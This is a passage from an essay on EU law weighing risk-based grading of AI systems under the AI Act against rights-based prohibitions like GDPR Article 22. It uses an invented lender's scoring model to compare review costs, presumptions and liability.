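Another objection is that companies assessing their own products have a reason to play down the risks. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, raised it in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, published shortly before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The paper also argues that human rights cannot be balanced against companies' interests. One of its examples is software that guesses people's gender from their faces. Such software systematically misclassifies trans people, but many people consider it trivial. If its maker graded it as low-risk, it could do harm with no safeguards in place.

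Access Now would require anyone who wants to develop or deploy an AI system, in any field, to show through a human rights impact assessment that the system doesn't violate rights. It would ban some uses, such as identifying people remotely by their faces, because it thinks no safeguard could make them acceptable. Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta later criticized the AI Act on similar grounds in *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, arguing that its move away from the GDPR's approach weakens its protection of human rights.

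European courts constantly balance rights through the proportionality test, as the German Constitutional Court did with police data, so the claim that nobody may balance them is too strong. In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) dispute the common view that EU regulation of AI is fundamentally driven by rights. They warn against taking its language of rights at face value and explain the rules by Europe's culture, politics and history. Access Now itself would allow some risk assessment after the human rights assessment is complete, to decide what should follow from it.

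Its point about self-assessment is harder to answer. Under the proportionality test, a company has to justify itself to a judge, whereas a provider who judges residual risk has already paid to develop the product. Defenders of grading can rightly say that this is a flaw in how the AI Act assigns the job, not in grading itself, since outside bodies already approve heart valves. But outside approval takes time and money, and an assessor whom the provider chooses and pays also has reasons to be lenient.

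Critics also say that risk assessment presents political choices as technical ones. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) calls this a "science charade," a phrase from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner. For example, when American regulators had to decide how much of a carcinogen food could contain, they had only animal studies. They converted the results to humans using a factor of one hundred, which looked scientific but was a policy decision.

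The invented lender's figures also contain such a choice, because they count people who were refused and would have repaid but leave out people who got a loan and could not repay it. A lender could cut wrongful refusals to zero by approving everyone. Any threshold therefore trades one kind of mistake against another, and Orwat and colleagues point out that the right balance differs between fields. Doctors usually worry more about missing an illness, while criminal courts worry more about convicting the innocent. An engineer who picks an error measure for a scoring program decides how to weigh such mistakes, perhaps without noticing.

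In *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, Palumbo (2025) extends the worry to the EU's newer rules on "systemic" risks, under which somebody has to decide what counts as a danger to society as a whole.

But bright-line rules also hide value choices. The legislature that wrote Article 22 decided that human involvement was worth some loss of accuracy, and it never said how much. Critics can at least dispute a published error rate. Risk regulation also need not be presented as pure measurement. Vargas and De Gregorio observe that the EU has increasingly based it on constitutional values, such as fundamental rights and democracy, instead of scientific evidence. This makes the value choices easier to see, but it also weakens the claim that grading is more objective.

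Kaminski's most basic criticism is that, under risk regulation, regulators usually assume people will use a technology and ask how to fix it. She contrasts this with precaution, under which regulators may act against a serious harm before anyone has proved cause and effect. Someone managing the risks of a lender's scoring program will look for better data or a better threshold, and is unlikely to conclude that the lender should not score people at all.

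Orwat and colleagues find the same attitude in the history of the AI Act. The Commission considered rules that would apply to systems at every level of risk, and found that they would make enforcement of existing fundamental rights law more effective. It rejected them because of the cost to authorities and companies. Orwat and colleagues conclude that the Commission accepted some rights violations in return for savings and innovation, and that people harmed by systems below the high-risk tier get less protection than others.

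The Commission could answer that limiting the regulatory burden also helps protect rights. If every spreadsheet tool needed the same paperwork as a program that sorts job applicants, authorities would have less time to check whether people had completed it honestly.

### The case for grading

In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) defends graded risk assessment and criticises the AI Act for doing too little of it. The technology industry association CCIA Europe supported the study. He argues that the Act does not properly weigh risks against benefits, relies too little on evidence, and sorts systems by type instead of case by case. As a result, he says, it regulates some systems too strictly and others not strictly enough.

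Ebers counts failure to use AI as a harm. If legal uncertainty delays the hypothetical lender's better model by a year, 300 more people are wrongly refused. That is a good argument against slow procedures, but Article 22 would not cause this delay, because a lender that has an exception for its old model can usually rely on it for the new one. The AI Act is more likely to cause a delay, because a substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment.

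How strictly a graded law treats the lender depends on what the law is trying to achieve. Ebers takes from the American legal scholar Cary Coglianese a list of four possible aims, which lead to very different results for the better model:

- *Eliminate all risk.* The lender may not use the model, since it will always refuse some people wrongly.
- *Reduce risk to an acceptable level.* If the limit is 5% of refusals, the better model passes without any review and the old one fails.
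- *Reduce risk until the cost becomes unbearable.* A profitable lender can afford €200,000, so it must review every refusal.
- *Balance the reduction in risk against its cost.* Full review costs about €1,860 for each extra correction and prevents €800 of harm, so the lender should review only contested refusals.

Ebers reads the AI Act as pursuing a balance. But Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which seems closer to the second and third aims.

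He also concedes that risk-based regulation works best for harms that people can quantify, and he asks whether another technique, such as a rights-based approach, might be better for harms they can't. Wrongful refusals can be counted, at least in principle, but there is no similar way to measure the applicant's complaint that nobody heard her.

Supporters of grading have a stronger argument when they say that a ban on automation targets the wrong thing. Article 22 requires an exception for the lender's 90,000 automatic approvals, which please nearly everyone, but it doesn't apply if an officer conscientiously considers a biased score. Defenders of the prohibition can reply that discrimination law and the rest of the GDPR still apply to the officer's decision, and that a legislature could easily exempt approvals. The reply about approvals is convincing, but the one about biased scores is weaker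 because a single applicant can hardly prove such a bias.

A prohibition on AI decisions may also protect worse human ones. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, notes that the GDPR embraced a right to a human decision and that American law, especially criminal justice, is moving in the same direction, but that no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he examines the possible justifications for the right and finds none of them convincing. He would rather give people a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

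He has support from experiments in which reviewers missed errors or added their own. Governments, and perhaps public opinion, are on the other side. *The right to human decision* reports that authorities with jurisdiction over most of the world's population, including the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States, have endorsed some version of the right. Their endorsement doesn't show that the right is justified.

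In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) respond to arguments like Huq's. They argue that bad human decisions do not by themselves justify machine ones, and that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. The second claim is plausible when a judge sentences a teenager, but less obvious for a €5,000 loan, where most applicants probably just want the money.

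Huq's right to a better decision would also be hard to use in practice. A refused applicant would have to show that another method would have been more accurate, including for people like her. She has no access to the data, and even the lender has incomplete data on refused applicants. Somebody would have to test the alternatives on whole groups of applicants and decide which mistakes matter most. The right would therefore need something very like a graded assessment, with the same room for dispute about how to measure harm.

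A bright-line rule need not make an authority waste effort on trivial automated decisions, because a rule that binds everyone does not have to be enforced against everyone with equal energy. Kaminski describes a British version of risk regulation in which authorities direct their inspections at the greatest dangers, and an authority can enforce a prohibition the same way. A bright line can also reduce the work each case requires. The Dutch authority did not have to measure how accurate Uber's software was, because it found that nobody had reviewed the suspensions.

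### Combining the two

Each approach seems better suited to a different problem. A rule can settle for everybody whether an applicant deserves to be heard, because the answer doesn't depend on the program's error rate. But somebody has to measure the program's results to find out whether it is biased against recent immigrants.

A legislature could therefore combine a firm core prohibition with graded duties. The prohibition might prevent anyone from losing a loan, a job or a benefit through an automated decision without first having the chance to speak to a person. A refusal would stay provisional for two weeks, and an officer with authority to change it would have to hear anyone who objected. A lender, for example, could not avoid this duty by showing that its model was accurate. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions,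 modelled on due process, in addition to rules about systems as a whole.

Beyond that core, the law could require more extensive checks when more people are affected or the harm is more severe. The invented lender might have to review a random sample of 1,000 refusals a year, which would cost €20,000. With the better model, about 30 of those refusals would be wrong, and the officer would spot about 15. If 11 of the 15 concerned recent immigrants, the lender would know to investigate how the model treats that group. It could learn more by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model had refused and seeing who repaid, though it would have to bear the losses.

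This would fix the rigidity of Article 22 for approvals and for refusals that nobody minds. Its main drawback is for people who are wrongly refused and say nothing, since under the present prohibition a lender without an exception has to consider their files too. Refusals that are now quick would also take longer, and companies would argue about which losses belong in the core.

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers, discusses a related idea, a three-layer regime that would take burdens off small businesses. The Institute would accept a more risk-based approach only if it protected fundamental rights better overall. Access Now would presumably reject that compromise, because judging protection overall means that gains for some people could make up for losses to others.

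Presumptions are another way to combine a rule with an assessment. The law could presume that a decision was automated if the officer agreed with the program, or that a system was high-risk if its provider had never tested it. The burden of proving otherwise would fall on the company, which has the information.

Suppose a country has 100 lenders, 60 of which only pretend to review refusals, and the authority has €500,000 a year for investigations that cost €50,000 each. It can investigate ten lenders a year, and if it picks them at random it will expose about six. With a presumption, all 100 lenders have to produce evidence. If that costs each of them €5,000, the total is again €500,000, but the lenders pay it, and the 40 that did nothing wrong pay €200,000 of it.

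The result then depends on what counts as proof. If a signed statement from the officer is enough, all 60 will produce one. Testing whether the officer catches planted errors would be better evidence than how often she disagrees with the program, but someone has to design the tests and keep them secret from her.

Liability would help under both approaches, because a fine or a new risk plan gives nothing to the person who lost her loan. Kaminski points out that risk regulation usually lacks compensation. She adds that letting affected people sue respects their dignity and shows regulators where the rules fail. Without that feedback, regulators often rely on the industry to tell them how to update the rules, and may come to serve its interests.

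*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) would make liability the main instrument. If companies had to remedy every breach of the law, they would need to know what data went into their systems and how to retrain them. The paper also proposes dividing liability between developers and deployers according to the source of the harm. Data can become misleading because the world changes, as when a recession makes old repayment records useless, or because somebody manipulates it to get a better result.

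In the invented example, ordinary liability would barely influence the lender. Few of the 300 wrongly refused applicants would sue, because each could win only €800, which wouldn't pay for a lawyer, and would have to prove that she would have repaid the loan. If 5% sued and won, the lender would pay €12,000 a year, so it would have little reason to spend €200,000 on reviewing every refusal. A collective action for all 300 would raise the bill to €240,000. A fixed minimum payment for every unlawful refusal would remove the need to prove repayment, but it would also compensate people who lost nothing, and the lender would probably recover some of the money by charging other borrowers more.
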